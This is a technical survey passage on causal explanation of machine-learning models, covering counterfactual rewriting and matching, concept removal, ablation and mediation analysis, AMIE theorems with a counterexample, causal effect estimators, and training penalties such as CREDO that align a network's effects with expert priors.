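Reber and colleagues found that, for several leading reward models, the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than the observed differences in reward. The well-known tendency of reward models to give long answers higher scores may therefore be mostly an artefact of how people measured it.

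### Finding a similar example

Matching compares the original review with an existing one instead of a rewritten one. To estimate the effect of better service, one looks for a review that praises the service and agrees with the original on food, ambience and noise. Abraham and colleagues used this as a simple baseline, and it beat almost all the more elaborate explanation methods they tried. But the two reviews can also differ in anything the labels don't cover, including the restaurant, the writer and the length.

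Gat and colleagues compared the errors of matching and rewriting, measuring how far each estimate was from the effect found with human-written versions. The average error was 0.28 to 0.32 for rewriting, 0.58 for a simple matching baseline and 0.66 for matching at random. Training a network to recognise which reviews make good substitutes reduced the error of matching to 0.52. Adding the human-written versions to the pool of candidates reduced it to 0.09, so the main difficulty is that the pool rarely contains a good match. Matching can be up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting, which makes it useful when there are many predictions to explain.

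Many purposes only require ranking concepts correctly. Gat and colleagues prove that approximate counterfactuals rank effects correctly, whereas a method that uses only observed data can get the order wrong. The proof assumes the approximations are right on average, but accidental changes can easily violate this assumption.

*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) proves that two estimated effects are in the right order if each is off by less than half the difference between the true effects. But nobody can check how large the errors are without the true counterfactuals.

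Oublal and colleagues work with time series, where a single time step, like a single pixel, means little on its own. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each series by a few active features from a large learned collection. They then change one feature, decode the result into a new series, and feed it to the model under study. Their method outperformed existing ones on eight datasets. It needs no labelled concepts, but someone still has to work out what each learned feature means, and a feature may not correspond to anything people recognise.

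### Removing a concept from a representation

Feder and colleagues change the network's internal representation of a text rather than the text itself. Their method, CausaLM, continues BERT's training with two extra tasks. The first trains one part of the network to predict the concept of interest from the representation, and trains the rest of BERT to make that prediction less accurate. The second trains the network to predict a control concept, a possible confounder that the representation should retain. They then train one classifier on the original representation and another on the altered one, and measure the concept's effect as the average absolute difference between the two classifiers' output probabilities.

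CausaLM estimated that adjectives had an effect of 0.385 on a classifier of positive and negative reviews. Deleting the adjectives from the texts gave 0.397, while the observed difference between texts with many and few adjectives was only 0.01. CausaLM was less accurate for small effects. In balanced data on people's moods, it estimated effects of 0.125 for gender and 0.046 for race, when the true values were 0.086 and 0.014. The method itself may account for some of the excess, because two separately trained classifiers will rarely agree exactly, and absolute differences can't cancel out.

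The main risk is that BERT loses information about more than the target concept. An earlier method called iterative nullspace projection removes whatever predicts the concept without protecting other information. It gave 0.313 for gender and 0.591 for race, perhaps because it also removed information about other concepts. With CausaLM, accuracy in predicting the control concepts, which it protects, fell by 2 to 10 percentage points, and accuracy may have fallen further for unprotected concepts.

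CausaLM also compares two different classifiers, the original and one trained without access to adjectives. The second can learn to rely on other words, so its output doesn't show what the original would do without adjectives. Abraham and colleagues suspect that this is why nullspace projection, which keeps the original classifier, did better than CausaLM on the restaurant reviews. Neither method can show what happens when service changes from bad to good, because both can only remove a concept.

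### Intervening on internal units

Internal units are easier to intervene on than concepts, because overwriting a unit's value requires no new text or image. Choosing the new value is the difficult part.

The made-up BMI network from the earlier sections has two hidden units, h1 = max(0, c − m) and h2 = max(0, m + d − 1), and predicts Ŷ = 20 + 4·h1 − h2. For someone without a dog who runs 20 miles a week (m = 2) and eats 3,000 calories a day (c = 3), both units are 1 and Ŷ is 23. Here are three interventions on h1, supposing that its average over the data is 1.5:

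| Intervention | New value of h1 | Ŷ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set it to zero (zero ablation) | 0 | 19 | −4 |
| Set it to its average (mean ablation) | 1.5 | 25 | +2 |
| Use its value for the same person running 10 miles | 2 | 27 | +4 |

Ablation removes whatever is specific to this case from the unit by replacing the unit's value with zero or with its average. The two versions give effects of opposite sign for h1 because they compare its value with different baselines. Both are valid, but "the effect of h1" is undefined until the baseline is stated. Zero can also be a value that a unit never takes in normal use, and the network may then respond as erratically as it does to unrealistic inputs.

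The intervention in the third row replaces the unit's activation with its activation on another input. If the two inputs differ in only one respect, any change in the activation is due to that difference. For example, one might run a language model on "the keys" and on "the key", then copy one unit's activation from the second run into the first. The effect could be the change in the probability of "are" relative to "is" as the next word.

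Causal mediation analysis uses replacement to divide the effect of changing an input into the part that passes through a unit and the part that doesn't. Reducing this person's running from 20 miles to 10 raises Ŷ from 23 to 28, a total effect of +5. Leaving the miles at 20 and setting h1 to 2, its value at 10 miles, gives 27, so the indirect effect through h1 is +4. Changing the miles to 10 while holding h1 at 1 gives 24, so the direct effect is +1. "Direct" means by any route that avoids h1, which here is the route through h2.

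In the example where education affected seniority, measuring these quantities required a causal model of people's careers. Inside a network, we can measure them without such a model, because running the network on the second input gives the mediator's value. Feder and colleagues describe how Vig and colleagues (2020) used mediation analysis to find which parts of a language model push it towards particular answers, such as a male or a female pronoun.

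Intervening on one unit at a time can miss the effects of redundant units. If the output is max(a, b) and both units are 1, setting either to zero changes nothing, but setting both to zero lowers the output by 1. A complete account would require testing every combination of units, which is 2ⁿ combinations for n units.

Effects are also harder to measure when the outcome is a whole text instead of a score. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a text generated after an intervention may differ from the original by chance as well as because of the intervention. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) treats the language model as a set of structural equations in which this randomness is the noise term. Holding the noise fixed shows what the original text would have been under the intervention.

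### Why gradients only approximate these effects

Replacing each unit separately takes one run of the network per unit, and a large language model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons. A gradient method needs only one backward pass, the calculation that gives the slope of the output with respect to every unit at once. It estimates the effect of a replacement as

(new value − present value) × slope at the present value

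For h1 in the example, the gradient estimate is (2 − 1) × 4 = 4, which is exact because Ŷ is linear in h1. But for someone who runs 20 miles and eats only 1,000 calories, c − m is −1 and the slope of Ŷ with respect to it is 0. The gradient estimate is therefore 0, even though replacing c − m with +1, its value at 3,000 calories, would raise Ŷ by 4. Plain gradients can miss the effects of inputs in the same way, and Integrated Gradients fixes the problem for both inputs and internal units.

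Gradients can mislead about concepts too. A 2018 method called TCAV finds a direction in a hidden layer that separates images with a concept from images without it. Its score is the share of images for which a small step in that direction raises the network's output for a class. In the bars data where the true effect of colour was zero, TCAV gave colour a score of 0.76. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between colour and class, but another possible reason is that TCAV counts a tiny positive slope as much as a steep one.

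*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to learn which replacements matter. It gives every component of a language model a score and improves the scores over many training steps. At each step, the method picks a random number k, leaves roughly the k highest-scoring components unchanged, and moves the others towards their activations on a second input. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. The method scored 5.6 on a public benchmark for finding the components responsible for a behaviour, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Scores can exceed 1 because some subsets of components favour the right answer more strongly than the whole network does.

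These scores rank components by how much each one helps a group preserve the answer, not by the effect of replacing that component alone. In the max(a, b) example, replacing either unit alone with zero doesn't change the output, but any group that preserves the output must contain at least one of them.

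## When does an effect in the model reveal a cause in the world?

Suppose a hidden quantity U determines the outcome, so Y = U, and a model's only input is a noisy measurement of it, X = U + noise. U and the noise are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear model has slope Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = 1/2, so it predicts Ŷ = 0.5X. Setting X one unit higher raises Ŷ by 0.5 but doesn't change Y, because changing a measurement doesn't change the quantity it measures.

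More data wouldn't bring the slope closer to the true effect on Y, and a less noisy measurement would move it further away. If the noise had a variance of only 0.25, the slope would rise to 0.8 while the effect stayed at zero.

### When the two agree

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, look for conditions that rule out such mistakes. For an input that is either 0 or 1, they measure how much the model's output changes when the input goes from 0 to 1 and the other inputs stay fixed. They average this over the data and call it the average model intervention effect (AMIE). It is the difference between two points on the partial dependence curve. Their first theorem states that the AMIE is nonzero for direct causes of Y and zero for all other inputs, under four assumptions:

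- The data are faithful to the causal graph, meaning that variables are independent (or become independent once others are known) only where the graph implies it.
- The model's output equals P(Y | X) exactly.
- No input is a descendant of Y, that is, a direct or indirect effect of it.
- There are no unobserved variables.

The theorem doesn't require knowing how the inputs affect one another. Cheng and colleagues give the example of biologists who know that gene activity drives the production of a protein but not how the genes influence each other.

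The proof is correct for inputs that aren't direct causes. Such an input carries no further information about Y once the other inputs are known, so an exact model gives the same output whether the input is 0 or 1. Changing a direct cause must change P(Y | X) for at least some values of the other inputs, but the proof's next step, that the average change is also nonzero, is invalid because the changes can cancel.

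As a counterexample, let x₂ be a fair coin flip, and let x₁ be 1 with probability 0.2 when x₂ is 0 and 0.6 when x₂ is 1. Y is the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂, but noise flips it 10% of the time.

| x₂ | P(Y = 1) with x₁ = 0 | P(Y = 1) with x₁ = 1 | Effect of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

The two rows are equally common, so the AMIE of x₁ is zero, even though x₁ is a direct cause of Y and all four assumptions hold. If x₁ were an independent fair coin flip, Y would be independent of it and faithfulness would rule out the example. Here Y is 1 in 30% of cases with x₁ = 1 and in 37% of cases with x₁ = 0, so the two are statistically dependent.

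The AMIE of zero is correct as an average, since adjusting for x₂, the only confounder, shows that the average effect of x₁ on the real outcome is also zero. The AMIE fails only as a test for direct causes, and averaging the absolute changes instead would give 0.8 and repair the theorem. The changes cancel exactly only by coincidence, but they could nearly cancel without one. If x₂ were 1 in 52% of cases, the AMIE would be −0.032, which is easy to mistake for zero.

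The second assumption requires much more than good accuracy. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) gives an example with three fair bits, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and a hidden coin flip that determines whether Y is x₁ XOR x₂ or x₁ XOR x₃. No classifier can be right more than 75% of the time, and one that always computes x₁ XOR x₂ reaches 75% without using x₃. One that always computes x₁ XOR x₃ does equally well without x₂. A model that returned the exact probabilities of Y would have to use all three bits.

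*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) describes a similar failure. A personnel variable had no causal link to the outcome but was confounded with size, and the models gave it a large effect. Their predictions were accurate on the test data but poor for what-if questions.

### Hidden causes

Cheng and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a hidden direct cause U can relate to the inputs:

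| Name | Structure | Would changing the input change Y? |
|---|---|---|
| Activator | input → U → Y | yes |
| Proxy | input ← U → Y | no |
| Standalone cause | U → Y, with no input attached | – |

Their second theorem allows unobserved variables but still excludes standalone causes. It states that the AMIE is nonzero for every observed direct cause, every activator and every proxy, though effects can cancel here too. They count proxies as correct because a proxy is a suitable substitute for the hidden cause in an explanation. By that standard, the slope of 0.5 in the opening example is a success. The standard makes sense for checking whether a model has picked up on the right things, but not for deciding what to change in the world.

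An input can also affect the prediction without being a substitute for anything. Suppose someone records the noise in the opening example as a second input W, so X = U + W. The model can now recover U and predict Y perfectly with Ŷ = X − W. W has an effect of −1 on the prediction, although it is unrelated to Y. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor, and *Feature salience* (2026) argues that current attribution methods cannot distinguish suppressors from informative inputs.

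W has this effect in the model because X is a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. U and W are independent, but among cases with the same X, a higher W means a lower U. The third theorem lists the situations in which such false positives can arise: the input causes a proxy, as W does; the input shares a hidden cause with a proxy; or an inducing path connects the input and Y. According to the fourth theorem, checking whether the input is independent of Y can detect the first two. The check would miss W if W also affected Y through some other recorded input, because W and Y would then be correlated.

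On an inducing path, every observed variable between the input and Y is a collider and also a cause of Y. (Cheng and colleagues also define a relaxed version, in which the variable next to Y needn't be a cause of it.) The earlier salary example contains such a path if hidden ambition affects both promotion and pay. Measuring everything as a difference from the average, suppose that

- seniority = education + ambition
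- salary = seniority + ambition

A network that predicts salary from education and seniority learns Ŷ = 2 × seniority − education. In the world, one more unit of education raises salary by 1, entirely through seniority. In the network, raising education alone lowers the predicted salary by 1, because if two people have the same seniority, the less educated one must be more ambitious. Testing for independence can't detect this error, since education and salary are correlated in the world.

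A standalone hidden cause, one unrelated to every input, acts like extra noise in Y. It can hide a weak effect but can't create a false one in an exact model, so Cheng and colleagues seem to go too far in saying that such causes make a causal interpretation impossible. They also expect low accuracy to warn users of these causes, but accuracy doesn't reveal the more dangerous kinds of hidden cause, since the model with W was perfectly accurate.

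### Testing the theorems

To test the theorems, Cheng and colleagues generated random causal graphs with 40 to 80 variables and simulated 10,000 records from each. They fitted logistic regressions and random forests, which combine many decision trees, but no neural networks. They then compared the true direct causes (including activators and proxies) with the inputs that had a nonzero AMIE:

| Hidden variables | Average agreement |
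|---|---|
| None | close to 100% |
| Up to six, none standalone | 84–99% |
| Two standalone | 80–86% |
| Six standalone | 69–74% |

The printed formula for agreement divides the size of the union of the two sets by the number of true causes, so it can never give less than 100%. They presumably meant the intersection, which would make the score the share of true causes that the AMIE finds. False positives can't lower that score, and a model that gave every input an effect would score 100%. They attribute the drop with hidden variables to false positives, but it must have another cause.

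Their count of inducing paths is better evidence. They found between 2 and 10 cases per 100 random graphs with four hidden variables. But real hidden causes may be less scattered, since ambition or family wealth, for example, can affect many recorded variables.

They also used simulated car insurance data, where the direct causes of the cost of a claim are the damage to the car, its value and theft. Logistic regression and a random forest were both 98.6% accurate. For logistic regression, the six largest AMIEs were all for categories of damage or theft, but the car's value wasn't in the top ten. For the random forest, a severe accident had the fourth largest AMIE, 0.17, even though accidents affect the cost only through other variables. By the first theorem, that AMIE should have been zero. So at least one of the two models was far from P(Y | X), even though they were equally accurate.

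### Reading a curve causally

An expert may want to know how Y responds to an input, as well as whether the input is a cause. Zhao and Hastie name three requirements for reading this response from a partial dependence curve. The model must predict well, so that it is hopefully close to the real mechanism. The analyst must know enough about the causal graph to be sure that the other inputs satisfy the back-door condition. The analyst also needs suitable plots, such as partial dependence and individual curves.

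The back-door condition is the most demanding of these, since it fails if the input affects any other input. It can hold for one input but not another, so some of a model's curves may be causal for Y while others aren't.

Zhao and Hastie assumed that air pollution doesn't cause any of the other inputs in the Boston house price data, such as crime or distance from the city. In the three kinds of tree model they fitted, predicted prices hardly changed as the concentration of nitrogen oxides rose to about 0.67, then fell. Economists had earlier assumed a smooth response. Zhao and Hastie left open whether the drop is causal or due to unrecorded confounders.

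Distance to the main employment centres is different because it can affect other inputs, such as crime. Houses farther out cost more in the raw data, and Zhao and Hastie take this as the total effect of distance, since nothing else in the data is likely to cause a district's location. The partial dependence curve slopes the other way because it holds the other inputs fixed and so shows only the direct effect. Between two otherwise identical districts, people pay more for the closer one, mainly when it is very close to the city.

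Even a real effect can depend on how people currently act. Zhao and Hastie describe a model of pneumonia patients that predicted a lower risk of death for those with asthma. Hospital policy was to send asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. Asthma may have lowered the risk under that policy, but if a hospital used the model to send asthmatics home, they would no longer get the treatment that lowered it.

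*Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"* (Zhao, 2024) distinguishes explaining a machine from explaining the real world. Explaining the real outcome requires assuming that no hidden confounder remains after adjusting for the other inputs. It also requires overlap (positivity) and consistency, which means that people whose input is already x show the outcome they would have if someone set it to x. The assumption about confounders holds automatically for the machine's output.

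That assumption can fail if the explanation uses interpretable features instead of the network's actual inputs. A hidden confounder can then affect both the features and the prediction, as Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) point out in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*. For instance, an unrecorded choice of camera might influence both the background of a photo and the pixels the network responds to.

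### Estimating effects on the outcome itself

Researchers interested in the real outcome can skip the prediction and estimate effects on Y directly. Flaxman and colleagues built FADO to do this. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that takes in a whole table of data and estimates, for each column, how much the average Y would change if someone moved that column from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. They trained it on simulated tables from 11 families of SCMs, where the true effects are known.

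FADO still can't extract information that isn't in the table. Flaxman and colleagues prove that the ideal output is an average of the effects in all SCMs that fit the data, weighted by how probable each SCM is given the training simulations. In the opening example, X and Y correlate at 0.71. If X caused Y without confounding, the effect would be 1.41 standard deviations of Y, and if a hidden cause produced the whole correlation, it would be 0. When everything is normally distributed, the two explanations fit the data equally well. If they were also equally common in training, the ideal output would be 0.71, which is wrong under either explanation.

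Other noise distributions can reveal the direction of cause and effect. LiNGAM, an older method, uses this for linear SCMs without hidden confounders. The table shows how well several methods' estimates correlated with the true effects in 500 new simulated SCMs of each kind:

| Method | Linear, normal noise | Linear, other noise | Hidden confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
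| Plain correlation with Y | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| LiNGAM | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| FADO | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

SHAP did worse than plain correlation, perhaps because a predictor makes little use of causes whose effects run through another input. FADO did well, but the structural causal models used to test it came from the same kinds of simulation as its training data.

FADO's results on real data were mixed. In a marketing experiment that sent emails to randomly chosen customers, the emails raised website visits by 0.22 standard deviations, but FADO's estimate was −0.01. It also gave an effect of 1.03 to a column that was just a noisy copy of the outcome. In a laboratory light tunnel, it gave its largest effect to a sensor that only records light. Across 124 randomized trials, its estimates had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured treatment effects. But random assignment removes confounding,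 and those effects were measured as differences in average outcomes, so subtracting two averages would have matched them perfectly. Flaxman and colleagues recommend FADO for ranking inputs, not for estimating the size of effects.

*CAS* (Georgiades and Varnava, 2026) leaves the causal assumptions to the user, who lists possible actions, each with a baseline and a target level, and has to justify the usual conditions, including no hidden confounding and positivity. The method uses Shapley's formula to split the combined effect of all the actions among them. It then divides the absolute value of each action's contribution by the sum of the absolute values to get that action's share. Contributions of +3 and −1 become shares of 0.75 and 0.25, but so do contributions of +3,000 and −1,000, so the user also needs the raw effects to choose an action.

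In simulations with known effects, the average error in these shares was 0.107, compared with 0.173 for a method that considers one action at a time. As expected, the advantage disappeared when the actions didn't interact.

For real data, Georgiades and Varnava use a variant that explains which personal characteristics change the size of a treatment's effect. In an experiment that offered unemployed people in Pennsylvania a bonus for finding work, having exactly one dependant ranked 13th for predicting how long someone stayed unemployed but 2nd for explaining differences in the estimated effect of the bonus. The estimated effects were unstable. For one typical person, the estimate was −0.07 in the main run but averaged −0.15 over five reruns, with a standard deviation of 0.12. This variant also applies an ordinary Shapley method to a fitted model's output, but here the output is an estimated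 effect. Its results therefore depend on how good that model is, and they don't show what would happen if someone's number of dependants changed.

### Causal or associational?

The disagreement over whether changing a model's input has a causal effect or reveals only an association comes partly from notation. Cheng and colleagues define Y as the model's prediction, f(X), but then use Y for the real outcome when they ask whether an input is a direct cause of it. If Ŷ is the prediction and Y is the outcome, the AMIE is a causal effect on Ŷ, and the theorems describe when it also identifies direct causes of Y.

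*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists three kinds of claim from applied papers that, in its view, need strong assumptions about how the data arose:

- An input caused a prediction.
- Raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution.
- One input matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon.

Only the last claim needs such assumptions. One can test the first claim by changing the input and running the network again. The second is usually false because most attributions aren't slopes, which running the network would also show.

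People who agree that the effect in question is on Ŷ can still disagree about its causes, because they can differ on whether the system includes the causes of the inputs. Zhao gives an example in which x₁ and x₂ are random signs, +1 or −1, and the model returns x₂. Changing only the value of x₁ entered into the model does not affect the prediction. But if x₂ was produced by multiplying x₁ by a third random sign, changing x₁ at its source would flip x₂ and therefore the prediction. The recorded inputs and outputs have the same distribution whether or not x₂ was produced this way.

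Cheng and colleagues suggest using their result in reverse, to choose between models that predict equally well. Experts who already know the direct causes can compare them with the inputs that affect each model's output. In the insurance example, they would choose the logistic regression. A mismatch means that the model, the expert or one of the assumptions is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can respond to all the right inputs and still get the size or even the sign of their effects wrong. The salary network, for example, gave seniority twice its true effect.

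## How can training make a network's effects match expert knowledge?

The salary network from the last section predicts pay perfectly, but it doubles the effect of seniority and gives education a direct effect of −1. Someone who knows that education has no direct effect on pay can use that knowledge when training the network.

Kancheti and colleagues' method, CREDO (Causal Regularization using Domain Priors), adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty grows as an input's learned effect on Ŷ differs more from the effect an expert believes it has on Y.

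### Where priors come from

Kancheti and colleagues collect examples from several fields and suggest formulas for the shapes. In the formulas, t is the input, and a and b are positive numbers that someone still has to choose.

| Shape | Examples | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | race in a loan decision, skin colour in a face classifier | constant |
| Increasing | test scores and college admission | at |
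| U | dose-response curves of drugs, diastolic blood pressure | at² |
| J | BMI and mortality, alcohol and heart disease | a·exp(bt²) for t > 0 |
| Diminishing returns | number of employees and a factory's output | −at³ + bt² |

Some of these formulas match their intended shapes poorly. The formula for J rises everywhere, so it lacks the dip of a J. The one for diminishing returns rises at an increasing rate until t = b/(3a) and falls after t = 2b/(3a). An expert can use other formulas, because CREDO accepts any differentiable function. A prior can also cover only part of an input's range. For passengers on the Titanic, Kancheti and colleagues assume that the evacuation favoured children, so they require the predicted chance of survival to fall with age, but only among the young.

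The zero effect in a fairness prior often comes from a rule rather than from knowledge of Y. For example, a bank may have to ignore race even if race has some effect on repayment. Such a prior doesn't fit the definition of a prior as a property of the true effect on Y, but the penalty works the same way.

An analyst also has to specify which effect a prior describes. In an earlier example, a drug lowered BMI but also changed how much people exercised. Suppose the drug lowers BMI by 2 points at a given level of exercise, but people who take it exercise an hour less per week, which adds 1 point. A trial that gives everyone a free gym membership, so that everyone exercises enough, measures an effect of −2. A trial without memberships measures −1. If the analyst enters that −1 as the drug's direct effect, and the network learns the effect of exercise correctly, it will predict no change in BMI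 for people who start taking the drug.

### Matching slopes instead of effects

CREDO compares the slope of the expert's curve with the slope of the network's average effect, not the curves. An expert who knows that a curve rises by 2 per unit often can't say how high it starts, and comparing slopes requires neither a starting level nor a baseline. Slopes also take less computation, because one backward pass gives them for every input, whereas an average effect takes many runs of the network.

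For the direct effect, let Z be the inputs that T affects, W the remaining inputs and t* the baseline. The average direct effect of setting T to t is

direct effect at t = E[f(t, Z, W)] − E[f(t*, Z, W)]

The baseline term doesn't depend on t, so it disappears on differentiation. Moving the derivative inside the average gives

slope of the direct effect at t = E[∂f/∂t (t, Z, W)]

The slope of the average effect is the average of the output's slopes. Kancheti and colleagues prove the same for higher derivatives, so one could also prescribe how sharply the effect curve bends. CREDO uses only first derivatives.

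In the made-up BMI network, for example, with all four people's intake set to 1,500 calories, the output's slope is 4 points per 1,000 calories for three of them and 0 for the one who runs 20 miles. The average slope is therefore 3 points per 1,000 calories. The average output also rises by 3 points, from 20.5 at 1,000 calories to 23.5 at 2,000.

### The penalty

For N training records, the penalty is

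R = (1/N) Σⱼ max(0, ‖∇f(xⱼ) ⊙ M − G(xⱼ)‖₁ − ε)

Here ∇f(xⱼ) lists the slopes of the output with respect to each input at record j. The mask M has a 1 for inputs with a prior and a 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so slopes without a prior become zero. G(xⱼ) holds the slopes of the expert's curves at that record, with zeros where there is no prior. The double bars add up the absolute differences, and ε is the tolerance for that total, not for each prior separately.

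Training then minimises

prediction loss + λ₁ · R

where λ₁ determines how much the priors count against accuracy. A classifier has a set of slopes for each class, and Kancheti and colleagues found that the method worked better on the raw class scores (logits) than on the probabilities computed from them.

Suppose that at one record the output has a slope of 0.5 with respect to T and 2 with respect to a mediator Z. The expert's slope for T is 1, and the tolerance is 0.1. If the prior is about the direct effect, the penalty for this record is |0.5 − 1| − 0.1 = 0.4.

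If it concerns the total effect, one also has to know how Z responds to T. The total derivative adds the contributions of all the mediators:

dŶ/dT = ∂Ŷ/∂T + Σₖ (∂Ŷ/∂Zₖ) · (dZₖ/dT)

Suppose Z falls by 1 when T rises by 1. The total derivative is 0.5 + 2 × (−1) = −1.5, and the penalty is |−1.5 − 1| − 0.1 = 2.4. The direct prior nearly holds, but the total effect has the wrong sign.

When mediators affect one another, CREDO works through them in causal order. In the BMI model, dogs affect miles and miles affect calories. If each dog adds 5 miles a week and each mile adds 50 calories a day, each dog adds 250 calories a day. The total slope for dogs is the direct slope, plus 5 times the slope for miles, plus 250 times the slope for calories. Kancheti and colleagues estimate the effects on each mediator with a linear regression, fitted separately from the network. A hidden common cause of dogs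 and miles would bias the regression, and the network would then learn to compensate for an influence that doesn't exist.

Natural direct effects need the same regressions. The penalty still uses partial derivatives, but with the mediators set to the values they would take if T were at its baseline.

A network can also satisfy a total prior in more than one way. In the example above, training could raise the slope for T from 0.5 to 3, or lower the slope for Z from 2 to −0.5. Both give a total effect of 1, so only the data can distinguish between them.

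A correct prior on the direct effect doesn't guarantee a correct total effect either. In the salary example, education has no direct effect on pay but a total effect of 1. Without a prior, the network learns 2 × seniority − education. One more year of education adds a unit of seniority, so the total effect in the network is 2 − 1 = 1, which happens to be correct. If a prior sets the direct effect to its correct value of zero, and education and ambition are independent and vary equally, the best remaining prediction is 1.5 × seniority. The coefficient on seniority is now closer to its true effect of 1, but the total effect of education is 1.5. Anyone who needs both effects to be correct has to supply priors for both.

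### One slope for everyone

The theorem is about the average slope, but R penalises each record separately. Suppose the four people in the BMI example all eat 1,500 calories, and the expert's slope is 3. The network's average slope is also 3, but with no tolerance the four penalties are 1, 1, 1 and 3, an average of 1.5. The penalty reaches zero only if the slope is 3 for everyone, and the network then can't represent the fact that extra calories affect BMI less in people who run a lot.

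The average absolute error is never smaller than the absolute value of the average error. A small R is therefore enough to make the average slope right at the training records, but the average slope can also be right when R is large. With a moderate λ₁, the network keeps differences between people that improve accuracy by more than they add to the penalty, and a larger ε would allow more of these differences.

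The stricter requirement is an advantage when the prior is zero for reasons of fairness, because a lender shouldn't be able to favour one race among the young and another among the old so that the average effect is zero. It is harder to defend when the prior is a slope taken from a drug trial, because a trial usually reports an average, which doesn't imply that the drug works equally well for every patient. Averaging the slopes before comparing them with the prior would permit differences between patients, but it would also permit effects that cancel out.

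### What slopes at the training records miss

The theorem also averages over all combinations of t with the other inputs, while CREDO computes slopes only at records in the training data. If those data contain only active runners, R never includes a sedentary person who eats 3,000 calories, and the network's behaviour for such a person can be as wrong as before. The positivity assumption rules out such gaps in theory.

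*CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov--Arnold Networks* (2026) handles the problem by averaging its penalty over a distribution that gives every region of the input space some probability. If a slope has the wrong sign at one point, it has the wrong sign in a small region around it, so the average can be zero only if there are no violations anywhere. A program normally has to estimate this average from sampled points, but it can draw new ones at every step. CREDO could match the theorem more closely by combining each value of T with the other inputs of a different record. Some of the combined records would be unrealistic, like those the marginal Shapley rule relies on.

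Inputs that are always 0 or 1 are a more serious difficulty, and many fairness priors concern exactly such inputs. Take a network that computes

2·max(0, x − 0.25) − 2·max(0, x − 0.75)

If a network outputs 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, the effect of x is 1. But its slope can be 0 at both values if the output rises only between them, where there are no data. A penalty on slopes at the training records would then be zero.

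In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) describe a related weakness in image and text classifiers, where a tiny change to the input can change the slopes drastically. They penalise the steepest slope in a neighbourhood of each record instead of the slope at the record. Finding the steepest slope exactly is intractable for large networks, so they sample points at random, search for steep ones with gradients, or compute an upper bound. On their benchmarks, this led to 20% fewer errors than the best earlier methods. In the example, the penalty would help only if the neighbourhood reached past 0.25 or 0.75.

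Comparing outputs avoids the problem. *Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, 2023) uses pairs of inputs that differ in only one attribute, such as two versions of a sentence. It penalises the squared gap between the change in output and the attribute's effect on Y. This also works for attributes that aren't inputs, if one can generate the second version. Like CREDO, it applies the same target to every pair, so it also suppresses differences between cases. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) covers the case where the target is zero. Training networks to give stable outputs when irrelevant features change mostly matched or beat penalising explanations, with gains of 3 to 10% in worst-group accuracy on two real datasets. Combining the two kinds of training did better still.

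### Earlier penalties on explanations

CREDO extends a line of work that began with priors that certain inputs should have zero effect. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) had annotators mark the parts of each training example that shouldn't matter, and added the squared slopes of the output with respect to those parts to the loss. They didn't train for large slopes on the relevant parts, because nobody knows how large those slopes should be, and they should be small anyway when the network is confident.

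Their best-known test used images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 55% of the test images right. A network penalized for relying on the squares got about 96% right, as did one trained and tested on images without them.

Kancheti and colleagues' zero-effect penalty differs slightly from Ross and colleagues' penalty, although Kancheti and colleagues call the two equivalent and therefore don't compare them in experiments. Ross and colleagues use a different mask for each example, and they take the slope of the log probabilities summed over all classes. With two classes, that slope is zero wherever the network gives both a probability of 0.5, however strongly the irrelevant input affects the class scores. The penalty is therefore zero at points where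 a small change in the input could change the network's answer.

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, object to slopes for practical reasons. Training on a penalty that contains a gradient requires the gradient of a gradient, which they say more than doubles the memory needed. Their method, CDEP, splits each layer's output into a part that comes from a chosen group of inputs and a part that comes from everything else. It carries this split to the final layer and penalises the difference between the group's share and a target. Targets can also cover interactions. To stop a network from recognising digits by colour, they set the target importance of each individual pixel to zero, so that only combinations of pixels could count. However, the group's share is a score from a decomposition and needn't equal the effect of any intervention.

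In a set of skin lesion photos, about half of the harmless cases showed a coloured patch and none of the cancers did. On images without patches, CDEP slightly improved a standard accuracy measure (area under the curve, or AUC) from 0.87 to 0.89, while the gradient penalty lowered it to 0.75. But memory limits had forced Rieger and colleagues to train with the gradient penalty in small batches and with little tuning. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) later found the reverse ranking on the digits with grey squares, where the gradient penalty scored 98.8% and CDEP 97.1%. On the skin photos, neither differed much from an ordinary network. Memory is also less of a concern for tables of data. CREDO made training only 8% and 12% slower on two small datasets.

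None of these penalties can express that an effect should rise. Gupta, Shukla and colleagues (2019), in *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?*, penalise only slopes with the wrong sign:

Σⱼ max(0, −slope at record j)

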